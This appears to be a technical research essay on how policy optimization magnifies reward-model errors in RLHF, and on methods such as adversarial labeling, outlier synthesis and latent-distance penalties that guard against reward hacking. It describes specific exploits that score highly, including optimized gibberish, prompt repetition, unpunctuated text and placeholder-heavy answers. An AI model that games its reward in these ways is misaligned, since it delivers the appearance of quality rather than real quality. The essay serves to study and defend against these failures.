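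## Which of these errors would policy optimization magnify?

Policy optimization magnifies errors that make bad answers score too high, because it searches for high scores. If a good answer scores too low, the policy misses it. An error that changes every score by the same amount has no effect. An interpolated label can be too high or too low, depending on how the true reward curves between the two parents. The LENS experiments can't show how much this matters, because they only picked the best of 16 answers.

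### Why average accuracy is the wrong test

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Suppose a reward model gives its top score to 0.1 percent of a language model's answers, all of them bad, and ranks the rest perfectly. Only about 2 in 1,000 random pairs contain one of these answers, so the accuracy is still about 99.8 percent.

Best-of-n selection picks a bad output whenever at least one of the n candidates belongs to that 0.1 percent, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

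| Candidates (n) | Chance of picking a bad output | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.84 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.91 |
| 8,192 | 99.97% | 8.01 |

The last column measures how far selection moves the distribution of outputs, calculated as log n − (n − 1)/n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies this formula to best-of-n, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats it as an upper bound.

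Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can magnify a rare error even more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give the policy that maximizes the penalized objective. In the notation used here, with β as the strength of the penalty, it is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

The best policy multiplies the starting probability π₀ of each output by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 0.1, an error of +1 in an output's score multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If a kind of bad answer would make up 1 in 100,000 outputs under correct scores, this error raises its share to 18 percent. With β = 1, the same error multiplies the odds by only 2.7.

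A strong penalty is not a complete defense. Wahi points out that a small change in the policy can concentrate probability on an exploit that the starting model already produces occasionally.

Accuracy also depends on which outputs the test includes. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) discusses a definition that counts a proxy as good if it correlates with the true reward on the starting policy's behavior. The two can still differ by any amount on behavior that policy never produces. Better validation results may therefore not hold once a policy is optimized against the proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes reward models that reason in words before giving a score. These models consistently did better on validation tasks than models that score immediately, but the advantage shrank, and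 often reversed, when researchers optimized a policy against them.

Scoring a few random off-manifold inputs can miss large errors that a search would find. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo et al., 2026) reports that a top-ranked reward model gave random tokens an average score of −3.4 and GPT-5's answers 17, but gave optimized gibberish 34 to 44. A developer who tested only the random tokens would have wrongly concluded that the model was safe off the manifold.

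### Overoptimization in experiments

In overoptimization, the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements, with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimized language models against them, and tracked the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

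d(a − bd) for best-of-n, and d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting level at d = a/b, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

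They also explain why some errors bend the curve downward and others only flatten it. Suppose the score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Then the share of each gain in score that is real equals

Var(true reward) / [Var(true reward) + Var(noise)].

If the two variances are equal, the true reward rises half as much as the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline in true reward mainly to outputs unlike the training data, where a pattern the reward model has learned stops holding. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop being better beyond some length.

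The amount of data also matters. In Gao and colleagues' tests, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Training on the same data four times did not change the gold score, but training on four times as much new data raised it substantially.

Aouad and colleagues revisited the question with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters then chose among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest gold score grew with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, so each further gain took far more data than the one before. This formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. It still explained about 95 percent when random disagreement changed 33.6 percent of the labels, which is consistent with random errors slowing the gains without changing their form.

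Their theory has an implication for synthetic data. If answers have independent rewards with standard deviation σ, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit applies however a developer turns the comparisons into a reward model. Under these assumptions, examples computed from the comparisons can't raise it, no matter how many there are. Real rewards are not independent, since similar answers tend to be about equally good. Synthetic embeddings rely on exactly that similarity, so they can help in practice, but only as far as it holds.

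The same divergence appears when a language model acts as the judge. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini scored answers against lists of criteria, and Qwen3-8B trained on those scores. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded answers to a separate set of difficult health questions. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72 percent. The gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Many late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but had little content.

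Nearly all of the training judge's errors favored the policy. It often credited criteria that the stronger judge rejected, but the reverse happened in at most 3.1 percent of cases. Some of this is leniency, because the gap was already 29 points before the decline. But as Yang and colleagues point out, a constant bias in the training judge could not make the stronger judge's score fall. The gap also grew, as one would expect if training favored the answers that the training judge overrated.

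### Two good styles and a bad blend

Programmers who ask for a bug fix may be equally happy with a complete corrected program or a short patch showing only the changed lines. An answer halfway between, which rewrites half of the program and omits the rest, is useless. Suppose both good styles have a true reward of 2, half-finished programs have −2, and all other answers have 0. Interpolating between the two good styles gives the midpoint a label of 2, so a reward model trained on that synthetic example may also give half-finished programs a score of 2.

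The table shows what KL-regularized training would then do at β = 0.5. At this setting, a score of 2 multiplies an answer's starting probability by e⁴, about 55, before rescaling.

| | Starting model | After training on the correct reward | After training on the interpolated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete programs and patches | 2% | 55% | 17% |
| Half-finished programs | 8% | 0.1% | 69% |
| Other answers | 90% | 45% | 14% |
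| Average true reward | −0.12 | 1.09 | −1.03 |

The reward model's average score would rise from 0.2 to 1.7 in the last column, so training would appear to be working.

The interpolated label gives the blend the same score as the two good styles it combines. The policy moves to half-finished programs here because they score as well as the good styles and the starting model writes them more often. If half-finished programs had made up only 0.01 percent of the starting model's answers, optimization would have raised their share to about 0.3 percent. A blend that rare could come to dominate the policy's answers only if the reward model scored it above both good styles.

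A linear scoring head would make the same mistake even without synthetic data, because it always scores a midpoint as the average of its parents. Interpolation therefore adds harm only for nonlinear heads, which could otherwise have learned the dip from real comparisons.

In the opposite case, the best answers lie between two mediocre ones, as in the earlier example of answer length. Suppose 92 percent of answers are too short or too long, with a true reward of 0, and 8 percent are of medium length, with a true reward of 2. At β = 0.5, optimizing the correct reward would raise the share of medium-length answers to 83 percent and the average reward from 0.16 to 1.65. If interpolation flattens the peak and gives every answer a score of 0, optimization leaves the policy unchanged, so the developer misses the improvement but the average reward stays at 0.16.

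Only upward curvature, which makes interpolated labels too high, gives optimization a false high score to find.

### Sorting the errors

The table applies this reasoning to the errors from earlier sections. The last column contains predictions from the formulas, not measurements.

| Error | Effect of optimization | Testable prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Prior shift, equal for all answers to a prompt | None | The gold score is the same at every n and every β |
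| Prior shift between kinds of answer | Magnifies it | The favored kind becomes more common as n grows, even where it is worse |
| Shrinkage of all margins by one factor | Best-of-n ignores it; reinforcement learning may slow down | The gold score is the same at equal KL divergence, but training may take more steps to get there |
| Curvature with a dip between the parents | Magnifies it | The gold score starts to fall at a smaller n when the parents are farther apart |
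| Curvature with a peak between the parents | Misses the peak | The gold score levels off too low but does not fall |
| Intrusion of a "good" label among bad answers | Magnifies it quickly | The damage is already visible at small n |
| Copied labels that stretch margins | Best-of-n ignores it; reinforcement learning overshoots | At the same β, the policy moves farther from its starting point |
| Copied labels that reverse an order | Magnifies it if the reversals share a region | A lead at n = 16 shrinks or disappears at n = 1,000 |

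**Prior shift.** Wahi notes that adding a constant to every score leaves best-of-n selection unchanged. The constant also cancels when the KL-regularized policy is normalized, but a shift that raises scores for one kind of answer relative to another does not. In the earlier example, annotators prefer refusing a risky request in 80 percent of comparisons. If a developer copies the other 20 percent so often that complying wins 60 percent of the enlarged data, the reward model favors complying by 0.41 points. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of complying by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

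Balancing a classifier can do similar damage if a developer subtracts its predicted probability from the reward. In the earlier example, balancing widened the gap in predicted risk between two answers from 4 to 34 percentage points. At β = 0.1, the penalty cuts the odds of the riskier answer relative to the other by a factor of 30 instead of 1.5. The policy would rarely give the riskier answer, even if it were much more helpful.

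Shrinkage that halves every score has the same effect on the best KL-regularized policy as doubling β, so a developer can undo it by halving β. Shrinkage may still slow training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the scores among the starting policy's answers. Halving all scores cuts V to a quarter and raises this minimum time by a factor of about 1.6. Training can be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model if its scores are too close together.

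Uniform shrinkage may do no harm in practice. Razin and colleagues note that developers commonly normalize rewards, and Gao and colleagues expect the scale to make little difference with Adam, a widely used optimizer that compensates for it. Normalization can't repair uneven shrinkage, though. Suppose a good answer leads a bad one by 2 points, and an unrelated error adds 1.5 points to the bad one. The good answer still wins by 0.5, but if mixing shrinks its real lead to 1 and leaves the error unchanged, the bad answer wins by 0.5.

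This could matter most late in training. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) observed in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that a prompt's answers become more alike at that stage, and reward models often give them nearly identical scores. Algorithms that divide by the spread of those scores then magnify any small errors that remain.

An intruding label falls among real answers, so the starting model may already write the answers that the reward model learns to overrate. If these make up 5 percent of outputs and get the top score, best-of-16 picks one 56 percent of the time. A curvature error might create a false peak in a nearly empty region that covers only 0.01 percent of outputs. Best-of-16 would find that peak 0.16 percent of the time, and best-of-1,000 would find it 9.5 percent of the time. Held-out comparisons can therefore reveal intrusion, while a curvature error in such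 a region may stay hidden until someone samples many more outputs.

In the earlier example with one halfway copy of each pair, the copied labels increased all margins by 29 percent. Unless the developer recalibrates the reward model first, this has the same effect on the optimal policy as lowering β from 0.1 to 0.078.

Reversed orders are more dangerous, and they could easily have gone undetected in the published LENS results. Suppose LENS trains the head to overrate 0.1 percent of answers, and picking one of them lowers the gold score by 5 points. At n = 16, the average loss is 0.08 points, which would be hard to notice next to the 0.77 points that LENS gained on HH-RLHF with eightfold augmentation. At n = 1,000, the loss is 3.2 points. Repeating the experiment with a few thousand answers per prompt would test for such errors. If LENS's errors are scattered at random, its lead should persist.

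### When smoothing should win

Interpolation might also leave a policy fewer reward model errors to exploit. It smooths the scores between real examples, which can flatten narrow spikes where the score is far too high.

Experiments on policy training support the idea that spikes matter. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp maxima. They assume that the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. Two answers at most δ apart then differ by at most Lδ, so if the reward model separates them by more than some larger amount K, it must be wrong. If a share q of the policy's answer pairs has this problem, the Bradley-Terry loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

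2q · [σ(K) − σ(Lδ)]².

With L = 1, δ = 0.5, K = 3 and q = 10 percent, the excess is at least 0.022.

Ackermann and colleagues therefore penalize the size of the policy's gradient, which steers training toward flat regions. In one test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on grade-school math problems with another language model as the judge. Its true accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 percent without regularization, but rose to 55.5 percent with a KL penalty and 67.8 percent with the gradient penalty. With a trained reward model and a 3-billion-parameter policy, the win rate against reference answers was 52.8 percent with the KL penalty and 59.2 with the gradient penalty.

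The evidence for smoothing the reward model itself is less direct, because the gradient penalty changes how the policy trains without changing the reward. The theory also assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose among discrete words. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may favor flat but incorrect maxima, although they did not observe this. An interpolated label across a dip could create such a maximum, as in the example of the half-finished programs.

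Yang and colleagues regularized the reward instead, by leaving out a random subset of the criteria at each training step. Dropping about half of them raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 percent on the science questions. The score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout, so dropout reduced overoptimization but did not prevent it.

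Whether interpolation helps should depend on the height of the spikes and the distance D between the parents. The curvature bound derived earlier for mixup shows that if the true reward curves upward at a constant rate ρ, the midpoint's label is too high by ρD²/8. With ρ = 2, this error is 0.25 at D = 1 and 4 at D = 4. Smoothing away a spike of height 3 is a clear improvement at D = 1 but a loss at D = 4, where the new error is larger than the spike and covers a wider region. Interpolation should help when a flexible head has little data, the parents are close together, and the true reward changes slowly between them.

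Training on mixtures of real embeddings can only flatten reward spikes that lie near the synthetic points. Those points always lie within the convex hull of the real embeddings, and optimized gibberish may well lie outside it. A thousand comparisons also leave most directions in a 2,048-dimensional space unexplored, so a reward model could be smooth between its training examples and still have spikes elsewhere.

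The size of the policy's gradient, read alongside the gold score, can help distinguish the two outcomes. In Ackermann and colleagues' unregularized runs, the gradient grew as reward hacking began. If interpolation has removed the spikes, both the gradient and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score should stay small. If it has created a broad false maximum, the gradient could stay small while the gold score falls.

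## Can off-manifold examples protect a reward model if they are labeled as untrustworthy?

Interpolation gives a computed point a mix of its parents' labels. A developer can instead assume that a point far from real data is untrustworthy and label it "uncertain" or "low". If that label is wrong, the reward model usually underrates some good answers, which is less harmful than scoring bad answers too highly. Such labels have helped classifiers recognize unfamiliar inputs and kept optimizers from settling on bad designs. For language reward models, the evidence comes from adversarial text labeled "rejected", and none of the experiments below used computed feature vectors for this purpose.

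### Training a classifier to be unsure

Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained BERT to sort texts by topic and added two kinds of synthetic example. For the first, they move a text's input embedding slightly, so that the network's internal features come closer to those of another text, and shift a tenth of the label to the other text's class. For the second, they move the embedding in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Earlier research suggests that this direction points off the manifold. The network learns to spread its prediction evenly over all classes there, because training minimizes

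ordinary loss + loss on interpolated examples − average entropy on off-manifold examples,

and entropy is highest when every class is equally likely.

The table shows results for a network trained on newsgroup posts in 20 categories. The detection score measures how well low confidence identifies movie reviews, which belong to none of the categories. It is the average F1 over confidence thresholds up to 0.5.

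| Training | ECE | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.6% | 21.7 |
| Ordinary, then temperature scaling | 8.2% | 32.6 |
| Mixup | 9.0% | 31.8 |
| Interpolated examples only | 6.8% | 43.9 |
| Off-manifold examples only | 8.0% | 55.4 |
| Both | 4.4% | 63.9 |

The off-manifold examples mainly improved detection. With a larger step size, training on the interpolated examples alone also gave an ECE of 4.4 percent, but a detection score of only 38.0. Detection remained poor when the unfamiliar texts resembled the training data. On posts from five newsgroup categories left out of training, using both kinds of example raised the score only from 2.7 to 9.7.

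The distance from real text matters a great deal. When Kong, Jiang and colleagues moved the embeddings too little, the "uncertain" points lay so close to real texts that the network became underconfident on those too, and when they moved them too far, detection got worse. The researchers did not check whether the points had left the manifold. Interpolation alone worked well with steps ten times as long as those meant to leave the manifold, so the two kinds of example differed more reliably in direction than in distance.

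### Outliers sampled in feature space

*VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) creates outliers as feature vectors in the layer just before a network's output. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the vectors of each class, draws 10,000 points from it and keeps the least likely one. A small extra network then learns to separate these virtual outliers from real vectors.

The experiment tested whether an object detector trained on 20 kinds of object could recognize that other objects were unfamiliar. At a threshold that accepts 95 percent of familiar objects, the best earlier method wrongly accepted 56.9 percent of unfamiliar ones, and virtual outliers reduced this to 47.5 percent. The next table compares ways of making the outliers.

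| Outliers used in training | ROC-AUC for unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Mixtures of real images | 0.61 to 0.64 |
| Real feature vectors plus random noise | 0.68 |
| Pure noise in feature space | 0.86 |
| Virtual outliers | 0.89 |
| Real images of other objects | 0.90 |

Using mixtures and noisy copies as outliers worked much worse than training without outliers. They probably lay too close to real objects, so the detector learned to treat objects it should have recognized as outliers. Du and colleagues give this explanation for another failed source of outliers, image regions that the detector had rejected as background. Virtual outliers did almost as well as real ones and required no extra images.

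However, virtual outliers don't protect the middle of a class. In the earlier example with 2,048 features, the least likely of 10,000 draws would be about 48 from the class mean, just beyond the real examples (43 to 47) and far from the midpoints between them (about 32). A bell-shaped density is highest at its center, so the method treats the empty interior, where interpolated points fall, as the most typical region.

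Later papers tried to place the outliers better. *Towards Open-World Object-based Anomaly Detection via Self-Supervised Outlier Synthesis* (2024) repeats the criticism that a point unlikely for one class may lie in a dense region of another, which would make its "outlier" label wrong. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) samples along chains between neighboring classes, with a safeguard against erroneous outliers. Unlike mixup, it labels a point between two classes as belonging to neither, and it reports better detection than virtual outliers. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) moves along directions in which real features hardly vary, where even a short step is unusual.

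### Pushing down what an optimizer finds

A "low" label addresses the danger more directly when an optimizer will search the model. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) studies design problems such as finding a protein that glows brightly. A model learns to predict measured values from a fixed set of past experiments, and an optimizer then looks for the design with the highest prediction.

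During training, they start from a real design x and take 50 steps in the direction that raises the model's current prediction f fastest. If x_T is the endpoint and y the measured value of x, training minimizes

½ · mean[(f(x) − y)²] + α · (mean[f(x_T)] − mean[f(x)]).

The first term fits the model to the measurements. The second lowers predictions at the endpoints and raises them at the real designs, so these effects cancel where endpoints fall among real designs. The method recomputes the endpoints as the model changes, which reveals new false peaks as they form.

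The loss favors lower predictions at x_T but doesn't specify how low they should be. If each prediction could vary independently, minimizing the loss would raise the prediction for each real design to y + α and lower the predictions for the endpoints without limit. In practice, smoothness prevents this because predictions for nearby designs can't differ too much.

Trabucco and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the average prediction at the endpoints is no higher than their average true value. The proof assumes that the true function changes at a limited rate, that the model's rate limit is sufficiently higher, and that the network trains like a linearized model. Because the guarantee is only about averages, the model can still overrate individual designs. The guarantee also covers only the region that the training search reaches, which is why the final search takes the same number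 of steps. A language policy searches through text instead of following gradients between embeddings, so it could leave that region.

The method was the best or within one standard deviation of the best on four of seven test tasks. Its normalized average was 0.985, compared with 0.750 for the same kind of search on an ordinary model and 0.852 for a search on the average of several models. On a task of designing a four-legged robot, searching the ordinary model gave a score of 0.29, below the 0.57 of the best design already in the data. But each method proposed 128 designs and only the best one counted, so these scores don't measure how many of the others were bad, which matters for a language model because users see all of its answers.

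This method may lead the model to underrate a good design merely because it is new. If α is too large, the real designs keep the highest predictions and the optimizer never moves away from them. Trabucco and colleagues adjust α automatically by limiting how far the average prediction at the endpoints can exceed the average at real designs, and the limit is the same whether the endpoints are good or bad. The ordinary model did slightly better on a task of designing short DNA sequences (0.977 against 0.945). Underrating new designs may explain this, although the gap is only about one standard deviation.

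### What a wrong label costs a reward model

A Bradley-Terry model can learn to give a synthetic answer a low score if the answer loses comparisons with real ones. It can't represent uncertainty about the answer, because it returns only a score. The closest available label is a tie, entered as 50 percent, but a tie also determines the score. A synthetic answer that ties with two real answers scoring 2 and 0 gets their average, 1, and one that ties only with excellent answers would get an excellent score.

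The table shows how each label would affect the result in the earlier example of half-finished programs, which blend two good styles, each with a true reward of 2. It gives the average true reward after optimization at β = 0.5, first if the blends are useless (a true reward of −2) and then if they are as good as the two styles.

| Label for the blends | Score | Blends are useless | Blends are good |
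|---|---|---|---|
| None (before optimization) | | −0.12 | 0.20 |
| Interpolated | 2 | −1.03 | 1.72 |
| Average | 0 | 0.98 | 1.13 |
| Low | −2 | 1.09 | 1.10 |

A wrong "low" label loses 0.62 points of possible improvement but still leaves the policy much better than before, while a wrong interpolated label leaves it worse. With these numbers, interpolation has the higher expected reward only if the blends are good more than 77 percent of the time. An "average" label protects almost as well as a "low" one here, because the policy already favors the two styles that score 2.

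The calculation assumes that each label changes only the score of the blends. A real scoring head uses the same weights for all answers, so a wrong "low" label could also reduce the scores of good answers with similar features.

### Adversarial answers labeled as rejected

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, look for overrated answers in text. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack a reward model R₁. An answer must score above the average of ordinary answers according to R₁, and its author is then rewarded with

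R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y),

where R₂ is a second reward model. They try values of λ between 8 and 12, so most of the reward comes from a low score by the second model. They keep the answers on which the two models disagree unusually strongly, pair each with an ordinary answer, and label the attack "rejected". They then add about 1,000 such pairs to the real comparisons and retrain the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack stopped working.

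The attacks also succeeded against three leading reward models. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model overrated answers that repeated the prompt, and human judges agreed that the overrated answer was worse in 100 percent of pairs. A 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model overrated gibberish in the middle of long answers (83 percent), and a 340-billion-parameter one overrated text without punctuation (79 percent).

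At a 79 percent success rate, about one "rejected" label in five would be wrong or would describe a tie. The labels depend on the second reward model, and Bukharin and colleagues tested how informative its disagreement is by comparing it with a gold reward model. Disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with quality among attacks, but only −0.05 among ordinary answers. Strong disagreement is therefore a fair reason to label an answer "low", but mild disagreement provides almost no information about quality. The method also misses any answer that both models overrate.

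With the new reward model, reinforcement learning kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps. Peak quality rose only slightly in the test with a gold reward model, so the main benefit was protection from overoptimization. Accuracy on RewardBench went from 83.3 to 84.0 percent, so the extra labels did not make the model worse on ordinary comparisons. The procedure took 672 GPU hours instead of 224. Adding many more than 1,000 attacks lowered the final quality, perhaps because the attacks were too similar and the reward model overfitted to them.

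### Errors in both directions

Adv-RM corrects only answers that score too high. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, also look for good answers that score too low. Their method, REFORM, generates these with a language model trained to write preferred answers. At each step, REFORM chooses among the model's five most likely next tokens to lower the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent. The resulting answer keeps the label "preferred". REFORM generates bad answers in the same way, using a second language model trained on reversed preferences. It steers these answers toward high scores and labels them "rejected".

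Pathmanathan and Huang made these variants for the 5 percent of training pairs with the lowest loss, and kept only those that the reward model ranked wrongly. This enlarged one dataset from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs. The retrained reward models were, on average, less affected by added verbosity, repetition and misspellings, but slightly more affected by capital letters. Accuracy on unaltered comparisons fell from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on HH-RLHF and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Each test set had 512 pairs, so these drops amount to about 3 and 9 pairs. When Pathmanathan and Huang left out the original comparisons and fine-tuned the existing BeaverTails reward model on the new pairs alone, its accuracy fell to 51.5 percent, close to chance.

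Readers can judge some of REFORM's labels from the published examples. One label is clearly right: for a prompt about how to attack a financial institution, the "preferred" answer is an oddly capitalized refusal, which scores −1.2, while the rejected answer gives real suggestions and scores 2.1. Another label is doubtful because many readers would find neither answer good. The prompt is about what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. The "preferred" variant is a garbled refusal that includes the word "rabbbiath", and the rejected answer suggests dirt, cat litter or crushed vitamins.

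A wrong "preferred" label is more dangerous than a wrong "rejected" one, because it raises the score of a bad answer. Pathmanathan and Huang argue that policies will not learn to write garbled text as long as the starting model does not write it and training keeps them close to that model. In their tests, best-of-16 selection and reinforcement learning preserved readability, though stronger optimization would weaken this protection.

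### Penalizing the policy instead

A developer can also leave the reward model's labels alone and discourage the policy from writing unusual answers. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, do this with InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each answer into a latent code and learns to discard information that does not help predict preferences. They record the codes of answers written before reinforcement learning, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and measure how unusual a new code s is by its Mahalanobis distance,

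D(s) = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)].

This distance measures a shift in units of the codes' standard deviation in that direction. If codes have a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 0.1 along another, a shift of 1 gives a distance of 1 along the first axis and 10 along the second. During reinforcement learning, the policy maximizes r − γD, where γ sets the strength of the penalty.

Across four language models, answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking had much larger distances than normal answers. GPT-4 checked for known patterns such as excessive caution and repetition, so the result may not extend to other kinds of hacking. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred answers from a Llama 2 7B policy trained with the penalty. Comparisons not counted in the table were ties. All the policies used InfoRM as the reward model.

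| Opponent | Helpfulness prompts (win / lose) | Harmlessness prompts (win / lose) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 28% / 24% | 39% / 16% |
| KL penalty | 57% / 13% | 30% / 24% |

The distance penalty helped most on harmlessness prompts, where Miao and colleagues found that InfoRM alone still allowed some reward hacking. On helpfulness prompts, it easily beat the KL penalty. They attribute this to the distance penalty restricting only the latent code, which leaves the policy free to change its wording.

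The method depends on InfoRM's latent space. In a standard reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to reward hacking, so a developer can't assume the same penalty will work on ordinary embeddings. Like virtual outliers, the penalty can also miss bad responses that lie between groups of good ones. If complete programs and short patches lie on opposite sides of the mean, a half-finished program may lie near the mean, where the penalty is smallest.

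A mistaken penalty is easier to undo than a mistaken label. A developer who finds that the policy avoids good new answers can lower γ and repeat the reinforcement learning without retraining the reward model.

### Who can check the label?

The methods differ in where their unusual points come from, what supports the judgment about each point, and what happens if the judgment is wrong.

| Method | Source of the points | Support for the judgment | Likely harm if it is wrong |
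|---|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold regularization | Real embeddings moved to raise the loss | An assumption about direction | Underconfidence on real text |
| Virtual outliers | The edges of fitted clouds | The estimated density | Distrust of familiar inputs |
| Conservative models | A search for high predictions | A guarantee on the average | Good new designs missed |
| Adv-RM | Text from an attacking policy | A second reward model | Good answers underrated |
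| REFORM | Text steered by the reward model's score | The language model that wrote it | Good answers underrated or bad ones overrated |
| InfoRM's penalty | The policy's own answers | Distance from earlier answers | Good new answers avoided |

Only the last three methods produce text that a person can read. Banerjee and colleagues estimated a cost of $1.30 per comparison, so annotators could check all 1,000 of Adv-RM's added pairs for $1,300. To check a feature vector, they would first need a decoder to turn it back into text, and the decoder may change what the vector represents.

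But text examples cover the space of possible answers only sparsely. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that their method can't generate every possible failure, and they expect robustness guarantees to require methods that work in latent space. A latent vector labeled "low" could protect against many similar answers at once, including ones that no attack has found.

Without decoding such vectors, developers can check whether any were wrongly labeled "low" by embedding good answers held out of training and measuring how close they come to the vectors with that label. If many good answers lie nearby, the label is probably wrong. If none do, the region may be empty, or it may hold good answers that nobody has written yet.
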